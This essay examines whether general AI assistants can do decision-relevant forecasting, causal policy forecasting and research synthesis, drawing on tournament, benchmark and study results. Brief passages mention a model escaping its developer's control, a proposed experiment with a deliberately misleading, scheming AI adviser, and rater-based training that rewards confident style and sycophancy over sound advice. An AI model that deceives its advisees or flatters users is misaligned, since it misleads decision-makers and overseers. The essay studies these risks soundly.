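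Nobody has established which parts of a scaffold improve forecasts. After the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* found that scaffolding choices made a much larger difference once everyone was using frontier models. But in the spring, Metaculus compared 33 features of the bots with their results, and none had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Changing the search provider made no clear difference either. One competitor in *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers* added many new components, assuming they could do no harm, but reported that almost all of them were terrible and that the more structured versions of the system did worse.

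The most consistent improvement came from increasing models' reasoning effort, which requires no scaffold. Metaculus ran eight models at both normal and higher reasoning effort, and every model did better at the higher setting. Anyone can change this setting if they know it exists and are willing to pay for the extra computation.

Building a good scaffold at least doesn't require a large budget. Hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in the spring, competing against forecasting companies.

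### ForecastBench

The other main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks it sets 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generates half of them from data series, for example whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual in a given month. The rest, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction platforms. ForecastBench scores the two halves separately and averages them. Since entrants answer different questions at different times, it adjusts each Brier score for how hard the questions were.

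*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. GPT-4, which was two years older, scored 0.131. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right on every question, the gap of 0.020 would mean that GPT-4.5's were typically off by about 14 percentage points. The models had simple prompts and no access to news. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated from the models' progress and expected them to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to January 2028.

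Specialised systems got there first. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several entries were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from a company called Cassi AI, whose system works in stages:

1. It breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them.
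2. It retrieves current information and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several models make forecasts from what is left.
4. Another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Cassi's system scored behind the superforecasters, but a gap this large would often arise by chance if the two were equally accurate (p = 0.41). Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were slightly further behind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). On questions taken from prediction platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, the first AI system to do so.

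Cassi's stages may add less than one would think. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in January, reports what the two leading teams said about their methods. Cassi was using its pipeline with o3 and GPT-5. The other team, xAI, gave an early version of its new Grok 4.20 model its standard search tools and the ability to run code, then averaged eight forecasts. Someone with a subscription and some patience could do nearly the same. Cassi's elaborate scaffold with older models and xAI's simple set-up with a newer one performed similarly, which is roughly what one would expect if a scaffold improves forecasts about as much as a few months of progress in the underlying model.

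### How solid is the parity result?

*Not So Fast* makes a fair complaint about the human side of the comparison, although its publisher, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' services and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, working mostly alone, and hardly updated them. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news comes in, and Good Judgment points to randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. The latest AI systems have also answered none of the questions that the superforecasters did, so the comparison depends on a chain of statistical adjustments that gets longer every month.

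The comparison is also unfair to the AI systems because it set a single model against the median of a crowd of superforecasters, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October announcement pointed out. A crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members. Cassi removes some of that disadvantage by using several models.

The Metaculus tournaments avoid most of these problems because the Pros, working as a team, answer the same questions as the bots in the same weeks. In July, Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh and cited the Pros' large margin of victory, which was accurate at the time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published in September, reported that the margin had fallen to 1.25 points in the spring results.

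Another criticism, which is harder to answer, is that ForecastBench's main competition shows entrants the market price for questions from prediction platforms. On a prediction market, people bet on an event, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Every entrant sees the price from ten days before the forecast is due. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied this price. Half of the model's forecasts were within half a percentage point of it, and the correlation between the two was 0.994.

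In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what an entrant would score by copying the market price every time. On ForecastBench's current index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 50. Copying the price would score 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Dominus then tested 527 entries against the price they had been shown. He found that 442 were reliably worse, and none was reliably better after allowing for the few that would look good by luck.

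Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Each beats the price when tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), and Dominus considers testing them alone reasonable because others had singled out both before the analysis began. So Cassi probably adds something to the price, but the evidence isn't overwhelming.

None of this refutes parity, because the superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36 per cent seemed about right. But parity here means that the two sides are about equally good at making small improvements to an estimate that a crowd has already produced, often for a question that is nearly settled. On half of the market questions, the price is within 5 points of 0 or 100 per cent.

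Plain models do much worse without the market price. ForecastBench runs its own simple models with and without it, and their typical score on these questions falls from 68.1 to 51.5 when the price is removed, barely better than always answering 50 per cent. These models can't search for news, so an ordinary assistant with web access would do better. Still, a board deciding whether to halt a training run would seldom find a market on its question, and much of ForecastBench's market half doesn't measure how well a forecaster performs without one.

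Good Judgment suspects that this dependence on markets persists in more capable systems. It cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system, the markets and superforecasters predicted the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The system did as well as the markets, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the markets on these decisions. In September 2025 they put the chance of a cut at 100 per cent, while market odds were in the low 90s and the AI system's forecast dipped below 90 per cent. That one correct forecast is weak evidence of skill, though, since market odds also made a cut very likely.

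*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for specialised systems. The system searches for news, uses a supervising agent to reconcile several forecasts of the same event, and corrects the result for biases that language models tend to have. It equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than prices from busy prediction markets. However, averages of its forecasts and those prices were more accurate than the prices alone, so the system was not just copying them.

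The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and questions that ask for a range of values instead of a yes or no. With new human forecasts, far fewer adjustments would be needed. Good Judgment expects that the forecasts from another single round would also go out of date, and would prefer a continuing contest in which forecasters update their answers and real decision-makers choose the questions.

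### What a six-month lead is worth

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised forecasters. He expected them to match the best humans by the end of the year. He gave the six-month figure in passing, but ForecastBench results suggest a similar lead. Specialised systems reached parity on that benchmark four months before the date Bastani and colleagues had projected from plain models, although that projection was very uncertain.

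A six-month lead adds little accuracy. Bastani and colleagues found that the best models' Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, or 0.008 in half a year. A forecaster who says 61 per cent when the true chance is 70 scores worse by that same 0.008 on average. Few boards would change a decision over so small a difference. For short-term questions about elections, prices and company announcements, the evidence clearly favours the redundancy objection. Someone who can wait half a year will probably get from a general model what a specialised forecaster offers now, if they let it search, run it several times and average the answers. The lead may shrink further as both kinds of system approach the limit of what anyone can predict.

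An average Brier score can hide a more serious difference, however. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a new model will escape its developer's control, and a forecaster puts it at 1 per cent. Understating the danger by a factor of five worsens the forecaster's expected score by only 0.0016, a fifth of the value of the six-month lead. Metaculus's logarithmic rule penalises the error more heavily. Against a rival who said 5 per cent, the forecaster would lose 161 points if the escape happened and about 4 points on average, twice the average loss from saying 60 per cent instead of 70. But an evaluator would need about twenty comparable cases to expect one escape, and a board can't wait for that many.

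## Can they forecast what decision-makers would need to know?

AI systems have caught up with superforecasters on questions that are written by others and mostly resolve within months. But a government considering a licensing rule for AI models needs to know what the rule would do, probably over several years, and whether a different rule would work better.

Good Judgment complains in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (spring 2026) that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly short-range and drawn from data series. Its clients usually want a range of outcomes with reasons, not a yes or no. No benchmark tests the earlier step of deciding what to ask. When Good Judgment had models write questions on complex topics, the models assumed data that didn't exist, left it unclear what would count as a yes, and missed the political context. Good Judgment has a commercial interest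 in pointing out these gaps, but they are real.

### One rule, three questions

Suppose the rule would require a licence to train any model above a certain size. An official could ask about it in three ways:

- Ordinary: how likely is an AI accident next year that does more than $1 billion of damage?
- Conditional: how likely is such an accident if the licensing rule passes?
- Causal: how much would passing the rule change the chance of such an accident?

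The conditional and causal questions sound alike but can have opposite answers. If D is the accident and L is the rule, the answer to the conditional question is P(D | L). Answering the causal question means comparing P(D | do(L)) with P(D | do(not L)), where "do" means that somebody sets L from outside without changing anything that came before.

Imagine 1,000 possible versions of next year. In 100 of them, a shock such as the theft of a dangerous model comes early. The shock makes an accident more likely and also makes legislators willing to act. Assume the rule halves the risk of an accident with or without a shock.

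| | Rule passes | Rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shock (100 versions) | 10 accidents in 50 (20%) | 20 accidents in 50 (40%) |
| No shock (900 versions) | 1 accident in 50 (2%) | 34 accidents in 850 (4%) |
| All versions | 11 accidents in 100 (11%) | 54 accidents in 900 (6%) |

The bottom row gives the correct answer to the conditional question, but it makes the rule appear to nearly double the danger because half the versions with the rule had a shock, compared with about 6 per cent of those without it. The causal answer comes from applying each column's rates to all 1,000 versions, which gives 20 + 18 = 38 accidents with the rule and 40 + 36 = 76 without it.

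In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the frontier model Claude Opus 5 gave an answer of this kind when asked about an American law to pause frontier training before the end of 2026. It put the chance of a billion-dollar AI disaster at 62 per cent if the law passed and 8 per cent if it didn't. It gave the law a 1.5 per cent chance of passing, and its explanation was that only a shock could push this Congress into such a law within weeks. That reasoning is sensible for the question asked, but an official who read the two disaster forecasts as advice would oppose the pause.

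FutureSearch now sells forecasts for which it prompts the model to imagine advising the decision-maker, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical in which other people react. The company expects this to work when the decision-maker is one identifiable person who supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A grant-maker meets all four conditions, but a legislature fails the first, and FutureSearch admits that it has not fixed its own example about the pause. A company that stops training for six weeks probably fails the last, since it can easily resume. FutureSearch has a track record for the underlying forecaster, but its evidence for the causal version is that the reasoning looks like a good human adviser's.

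Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Alexander that the cases could be split by more variables than the one used in the table above. Ten yes-or-no variables would give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel to forecast but manageable for an AI system. Someone still has to choose the right variables. Splitting by whether companies slowed down, for example, would hide the effect of a rule that works by slowing them down. Many of the combinations would also have no precedent, so the model's forecasts for them would be guesses.

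### Replaying a game

Nobody can directly check a causal forecast about a law, because if the law passes, nobody sees what would have happened without it. Conditional forecasts are easier to check, since we can score them whenever the condition comes true. Alexander reports, without figures, that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because the systems hadn't quite grasped the concept. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions, but wouldn't guess whether it had passed the average smart person. They hope to have a better measurement within a few months.

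For causal questions the institute uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. A researcher can copy a saved game, change one thing, and play both copies forward. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the questions included a condition that changed nothing. When the condition switched one civilisation's government to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, worse than answering 50 per cent every time. The conditional wording alone apparently didn't cause the worse score. Lee and colleagues describe these intervention results only as demonstrations, and a proper test followed four months later.

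*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested eleven models on 475 Freeciv worlds, with edits to features such as a civilisation's treasury, cities or attitude to its neighbours. It compared the effect each model predicted with the difference between the edited and unedited games. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting either no effect or exactly twice the true effect scores 0. Most models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance. But in the main setting all eleven scored below zero on its size, from −0.65 up to −0.08 for Claude Opus 5, so predicting no effect every time would have beaten them all. The models changed their forecasts too much in response to edits, and about as much for placebo edits as for real ones.

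A specialised scaffold, consisting of tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from −0.60 to +0.13. Randomness in the game limits even a perfect forecaster to about 0.39. On forecasting trends, the same scaffold raised Sol's score only from 0.27 to 0.37. This is better evidence for deliberate work on tools than anything in the ordinary forecasting tournaments, but the manual drew on 447 other Freeciv worlds, and anyone forecasting the effects of licensing AI models would not have hundreds of other countries' experience to draw on.

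Li and colleagues also had four of the models advise an AI player. Kimi K3 was the best at forecasting trends, but plans made with its advice did slightly worse than plans the player had reviewed alone. Advice from Sol and Opus helped, and those two were better at predicting the direction of an intervention's effect and at inferring what the other civilisations were like. Four advisers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that a board could choose the wrong tool if it relied on records in forecasting tournaments.

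### Better results from real trials

The best evidence on the other side comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. The models had no web search or scaffold. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the outcome varies between people), compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect from the other papers. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.030 for the older GPT-5.1 and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. The models' ranges also contained the actual result about as often as stated.

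Vivalt's results support the redundancy objection, since plain models made these causal forecasts about the real world and newer models make better ones. The contrast with Freeciv may be partly due to the models, since Li and colleagues did not test Astra, but I suspect the kind of intervention matters more.

Economists have run many trials of things like cash grants and job training, and participants seldom change their plans because of what other participants might do. A licensing rule for AI would apply to a handful of companies that watch each other closely, and it has hardly any precedents. Plain models may already be good at predicting whether a simpler reporting form would get more companies to comply. Predicting whether licensing would push AI training abroad looks more like predicting a game of Freeciv, where players respond to each other's moves.

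### Forecasts about AI itself

A licensing rule also depends on how fast AI improves, and forecasters have a poor record on that. In one Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to AI milestones that then happened, and specialists gave 24.6 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*. The institute's *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (July 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not expect AI to have certain biological skills before 2030, although models already had some of them when the forecasts were made.

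Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. The seven mathematical problems were chosen in 2000, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one. In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best known of the remaining six.

Some experts told Alexander that there may be no problem here. Things with a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty, and a forecaster who never had such a miss would be giving numbers that were too high. But one miss can still justify a loss of confidence. If someone is 80 per cent sure that these forecasters' "5 per cent" means 5 per cent when the subject is AI, and otherwise thinks that such events happen a quarter of the time, then after the Riemann proof their confidence should fall to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.05), or 44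 per cent, which is a big drop but well short of proof that the forecasts are miscalibrated.

The tournament figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover only milestones that happened. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave each of a hundred milestones a 10 per cent chance, about ten would happen, and the forecaster would have given each of those only 10 per cent. A fair test would also count the ninety or so that didn't happen. Errors in AI forecasts also tend to be correlated, since one unexpectedly fast year can make many forecasts wrong at once.

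That last excuse gets weaker each time it is used. A good forecaster who keeps guessing too low raises the next estimate until it is as likely to be too high as too low. The middle estimate would then be too low four years running only one time in sixteen, and Alexander says the estimates have been too low every year. The reply is therefore a fairly good defence of the Millennium forecast but a poor one of the repeated underestimates.

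Some forecasts have done better. Bastani and colleagues projected when models would match superforecasters, and the models did so within the projected range. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, credits 352 experts surveyed in 2016 with foreseeing the AI revolution.

Raising every forecast about AI would be a mistake, because policy depends on what new abilities lead to. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if models gained several hypothetical skills. That risk depends partly on whether models help novices in the laboratory. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial in which 5.2 per cent of novices with AI help completed three core tasks,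 against 6.6 per cent with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The models had done impressively on biology tests but did not visibly help novices finish the work. They dated from summer 2025, and newer ones may help more.

### More than a year ahead

AI forecasts for the end of the century are already publicly available. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four frontier models estimate the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Their median estimate in September was 6 per cent by 2050, with Opus 5 at 1.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra at 7.5. A government might well regulate differently depending on which of those two it believed, but the forecasts can't be scored in time to show which is more accurate. The dashboard also shows that the estimated risk by 2030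 is 1.42 times as high if AI capabilities grow faster than expected. That is a conditional forecast, so a regulator can't infer from it how much a slowdown would reduce the risk.

Forecasting in the strategy game Freeciv gives some idea of how accuracy falls as models predict further ahead. Across nine models, Lee and colleagues found an average Brier score of 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for 210 turns, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50 per cent. Models were also very overconfident. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), models estimated the level that a civilisation's treasury had only a 10 per cent chance of falling below, and at the longest ranges about half the treasuries fell below it. More capable models did better on average across all questions, but worse when a war or conquest broke the trend.

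Training is the obvious way to reduce errors in short-range forecasts, but a ten-year forecast made today can't be used to improve a model until 2036. In his Forethought article, Finnveden proposed using shorter forecasts to guide the feedback on longer ones. Researchers would tell different systems to reason in different ways, check that they had done so, and see which ways led to better forecasts on questions that resolve in one to twelve months. He wanted the lessons in a form people can understand, such as "arguments from analogy tend to work poorly". If a 100,000-word prompt happens to work on these questions, that gives no reason to expect it to work over ten years.

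Some lessons from short-range questions may be wrong for long-range ones. Assuming that things will stay much as they are usually works over three months, so researchers who study short questions would learn to do it. Over ten years, and on AI in particular, the same habit could be disastrous. Freeciv could help here too, because a researcher can learn from the first 30 turns which reasoning works and find out the same afternoon whether it still works at turn 210. Models trained only on old text would allow a similar check on real history.

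Another partial substitute for waiting for outcomes is to test whether a system's forecasts are consistent, for instance whether the chances it gives to an event and to its opposite add up to 100 per cent. Paleka (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found that results on such checks correlate strongly with later Brier scores. But the checks can't catch forecasts that are consistent and wrong, so 5 per cent for a Millennium solution and 95 per cent against it would have passed.

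Finnveden also wanted the laboratory to look for deception. One team would make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as it could on medium-range questions, and researchers would see whether the people taking its advice noticed. He argued that if those people made terrible forecasts, we should assume that a scheming AI could also mislead us about longer-range questions.

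## Do general assistants already synthesise research well enough?

An official considering a licensing rule would want to know what existing research has found about such rules before asking for any forecast. The history of tools for this job supports the redundancy objection, because companies built them in the expectation that customers would want them, without any campaign for better public reasoning. Google launched Deep Research in late 2024, OpenAI launched a product of the same name in February 2025, and Anthropic, Moonshot and Alibaba had their own by the end of 2025. The user types a question, waits some minutes and gets a long report with links to its sources. *CompareDR* (2026) compares reports from nine such systems.

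Academic researchers were working on the same idea. OpenScholar, which the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI first described in November 2024, searches 45 million open-access papers, writes an answer from the passages it finds, and then criticises and revises its own draft. *Nature* published the work in February 2026. According to the journal's news story, quoted by infoDOCKET (2026), AI firms had meanwhile used similar methods to add deep research to their commercial models and had greatly improved their accuracy. Google launched its product within weeks of the first OpenScholar paper, so it was almost certainly building the product already.

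### Where a report can go wrong

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes deep research as a loop. The agent, a model that chooses its own next action, plans, searches, reads, analyses or synthesises, adds the result to what it has, and chooses again until it is ready to write. Each stage has its own typical error:

1. Planning: the agent settles on an answer early and looks only for support.
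2. Searching: it misses the relevant study, or finds a similar one with different details.
3. Reading: it drops a qualifier, so that a proposed law becomes an enacted one.
4. Comparing: it counts five articles based on one press release as five pieces of evidence.
5. Writing: it lists findings without explaining how they fit together or where they conflict.
6. Citing: it links to a real source that doesn't support the sentence.

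A reader can catch the last error by following the link, but the second is much harder because nothing in the report shows that the agent missed a study.

### Tests on the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025 by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest tests of AI answers with human graders. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them. Sourcing problems were the most common (31 per cent of answers), followed by accuracy problems (20 per cent). The sourcing problems were usually that the source didn't support the claim or that the assistant gave no source.

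Gemini accounts for a lot of this. It had significant problems, mostly with sourcing, in 76 per cent of its answers, while the other three assistants averaged about 34 per cent. The assistants were also improving. On the BBC's part of the test, 37 per cent of answers had significant problems, down from 51 per cent in an earlier round the BBC published in February 2025.

The answers in the EBU's study are now 18 months old. The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures. Other groups have since run tests with different questions and graders, so their results can't be treated as updates to the EBU's figures.

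*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in six languages. Four of the six got more than 90 per cent right, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6 per cent. Even the strongest models scored 11 to 13 percentage points lower on one day's questions when they were not given answer options.

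Most of the errors came from searching. In 71.5 per cent of the 1,497 wrong answers, the chatbot had found nothing useful or had relied on a source with different details. It had misread the right source in only 3.3 per cent. One Hindi question asked about India's share of the world's merchant sailors, which the BBC's article put at 7 per cent. English-language sources gave 10 to 12 per cent, and the chatbot used those figures. Suzgun and colleagues also added false details to some questions, and models that had scored 88 to 96 per cent then scored between 19 and 70 per cent. A director who half-remembers an incident could easily include a false detail in a question.

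*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) checked every verifiable claim in the answers four models gave in May to 3,135 political prompts. All four could search the web and reason at length.

| Model | Answers with at least one false claim | Share of claims that were false | Source quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 0.85% | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 3.07% | 78.8 |
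| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 4.30% | 81.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 3.62% | 73.7 |

Claude cited the most reputable sources but had a false claim rate about five times GPT-5.5's, so an official who judged briefings by their sources would have preferred the less accurate model. The size of the gap is uncertain because the AI judge that checked the claims ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and may miss the same errors that GPT-5.5 makes. The judge also tended to reject claims that experts accepted, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

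Small error rates add up in a long report. If errors were independent, a briefing with 50 claims would have a 35 per cent chance of at least one false claim at GPT-5.5's rate, and an 89 per cent chance at Claude's. Real errors cluster, so both figures are somewhat too high.

But the official's alternative is usually a search engine, and assistants do well by that standard. The broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots handled them better (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026).

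For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. None of the chatbots repeated the main falsehood behind the sensitive questions, but some presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A regulator using chatbots to compare the laws of several countries could encounter the same kind of mistake.

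### Tests on research reports

Deep research products cite sources much more accurately than plain models. *O-Researcher* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of citations from Perplexity's product support the claim they accompany, compared with 81 per cent for Google's, 78 per cent for OpenAI's and 32 per cent for GPT-5 on its own. So the companies themselves have fixed much of a serious fault in the plain model by adding a scaffold, as the objection predicts.

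A supported claim can still be false, since the source may be wrong. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) checked reports automatically and found that 77 per cent of the statements in Google's were correct, compared with 76 per cent in OpenAI's and 59 per cent in Perplexity's. The two tests used different questions, so their results can't be compared closely, but Perplexity's good citations did not guarantee accurate reports. Both tests used models from 2025, and the false-claim rates in NewsBench suggest that newer models are more accurate, at least about the news.

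Omissions are a bigger problem. *DeepRewind* (2026) measured what share of the insights on a reference list an agent recovered. GPT-5.4 did best, recovering 40 per cent on one benchmark and 36 per cent on another, with a scaffold that makes the agent reconsider early conclusions. These figures probably understate performance somewhat, because a report can contain good points that the reference list left out. Even so, if an agent misses more than half of what the benchmark's designers thought important, its failure to find evidence is a poor reason to conclude that none exists.

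AI research agents have struggled to satisfy experts. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) tested agents running on o3, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 70 consulting tasks. Only 13 to 16 per cent of each agent's reports were acceptable. The agents also had to write code to produce the output files, so some failures may have been unrelated to research.

Many of these tests use AI judges, which make mistakes. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) describes judges that mistook tidy organisation for depth. One labelled a correct figure for the Chinese film *Nezha 2* as fabricated because it had no information about the film. Scores from such judges are more useful for comparing systems than for deciding whether any is good enough.

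### Did the specialised tools keep their lead?

OpenScholar's first results looked like a strong case for building tools deliberately. According to the University of Washington, OpenAI's GPT-4o fabricated 78 to 90 per cent of its research citations, while OpenScholar cited as accurately as human experts. Sixteen scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers to experts' answers 51 per cent of the time. However, OpenScholar's makers ran these tests themselves, and GPT-4o had no access to the literature.

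An outside test found a similar gap a year later. In *HiSciBench* (2025), 71 per cent of the references in literature reviews by SurveyX, a specialised system, could be verified, compared with 19 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-5 still scored 4.99 out of 5 for writing quality, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect its references. But GPT-5 was apparently working from memory, and the citation figures in *O-Researcher* suggest that most of such a gap disappears once a general model can search.

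The best direct comparison comes from *QUEST* (2026), which trained a model specifically for deep research. Four people ranked reports on 100 tasks without knowing which system had written them. OpenAI's product had an average rank of 1.83 (1 is best) and Google's 2.09, ahead of the QUEST model at 2.29 and another purpose-trained agent, Tongyi, at 3.79. The result is more believable because it went against the paper's own model. The graders judged readability, insight, completeness and whether the report followed instructions, but they were not asked to check the facts, so QUEST could still be the more accurate system.

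This evidence suggests that OpenScholar's lead in finding and citing papers did not last. The *Nature* story reports that it is still far cheaper to run than GPT-5 with deep research. The saving matters to a university that wants thousands of reviews, but a board that needs only one would hardly notice it.

Specialised tools may have a more durable advantage in the process they offer. Elicit, a commercial research assistant, lets the user set criteria for including studies, screen papers against them and extract the results into a table. Someone who disagrees with the conclusion can see which studies were included and change the criteria. A ranking of finished reports does not measure this, and *CompareDR*'s nine systems include neither Elicit nor OpenScholar. In *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, the librarian Aaron Tay values these reports as a map of the literature that helps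 people read and think, not as a review ready to submit.

### Summarising studies and judging what they show

General progress in AI alone has produced assistants that can write a readable summary of known literature, with links that mostly support it. The official also needs them to judge what the literature shows, and they have improved much less at that.

Suppose 8 of 20 studies of licensing rules found a benefit and 12 found none. The search tool happens to rank the 8 favourable studies first, and the agent reads only the first 10 results, 8 favourable and 2 not. It then reports, with accurate citations, that most studies found a benefit, although most of the 20 found none.

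*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for this. Its method records how likely the agent was to select each document, predicts which conclusion the unread documents support, and uses both to estimate the balance of evidence across everything the search found. On questions from medical systematic reviews, reversing the order of the search results changed this estimate 39 per cent less than it changed a simple average of the documents read. The method can't correct for studies that the search never found. The paper shows that a small outside team can work on a fault that citation scores don't measure, although OpenAI or Google could adopt the same method.

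Agents also give too much weight to a source that answers the question directly. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one plausible document with a wrong answer while keeping the question, the true records and the search tool the same. Agents did not consistently go back to the records to settle the conflict. An industry group might therefore be able to influence a regulator's briefing with a single well-written page.

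Expert readers notice that AI literature reviews lack judgment. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts compared reviews by AI systems and by people. The best model overall, GPT-5.2, scored below the human experts on every measure, with the largest gaps in how it organised the field and what research it suggested next. Those two qualities also predicted the experts' overall preferences better than coverage did, so longer searches alone are unlikely to close the gap.

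The models do better when they judge a single study. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* journals. All three AI reviewers beat the lowest-rated human reviewer on correctness, significance and evidence, and no human had mentioned 26 per cent of the issues they raised. They also repeated each other far more than the human reviewers did, so a board that consulted three models would get much less than three independent opinions.

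General models may well learn to weigh evidence too, but users give companies less feedback on this than on citations. A user can click on a bad link and complain, although only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links at all (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Hardly anyone complains about studies that a report left out, because finding them would mean redoing the review.

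## Why might strategic judgment lag behind coding and mathematics?

Bad strategic advice is even harder for users to spot than a study missing from a report. If an assistant advises a board to pause a training run for six weeks, the consequences appear months later and also depend on luck and rivals' decisions. This is a problem for the redundancy objection because much recent progress in AI came from training that needs fast, accurate feedback.

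### How training depends on a score

In reinforcement learning, a developer improves a model by repeating a loop:

1. The model attempts a task many times.
2. A person or a program scores each attempt.
3. The training software adjusts the model's weights so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely.

The loop has to run a huge number of times, so the scoring must be cheap and quick as well as accurate. Code and formal proofs suit it well because a program passes or fails its tests within seconds, and software can check a proof line by line. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* cites this access to ground truth as part of the reason coding agents are so good.

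Strategic advice has no test like those for code and mathematics, so developers rely on ratings from people or from another model, which uses a list of criteria or what it has learned from people's ratings. These ratings partly reflect the quality of the advice, but they can depend more on other things.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of a model's advice is sound, and that raters approve 70 per cent of the sound advice and 60 per cent of the unsound because they can check very little of it. The model's average approval is then 65 per cent. Learning to give only sound advice would raise that to 70 per cent. Learning to sound confident and well organised might add 15 points to everything the model writes, raising the average to 80 per cent. Training would then reward the change of style three times as strongly as the change of substance. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because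 the raters would keep making the same mistake. With code, by contrast, tests might pass 99 per cent of correct programs and 2 per cent of incorrect ones. A model that went from writing correct programs half the time to writing them every time would nearly double its pass rate, and a confident tone would add nothing.

The same pressure can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Finnveden wrote in a 2024 article for Forethought that it is easier to measure whether an AI system has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. He also wrote that it is easier to tell that a company has built a powerful technology than whether someone correctly forecast that releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe.

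### Understanding the world and building technology

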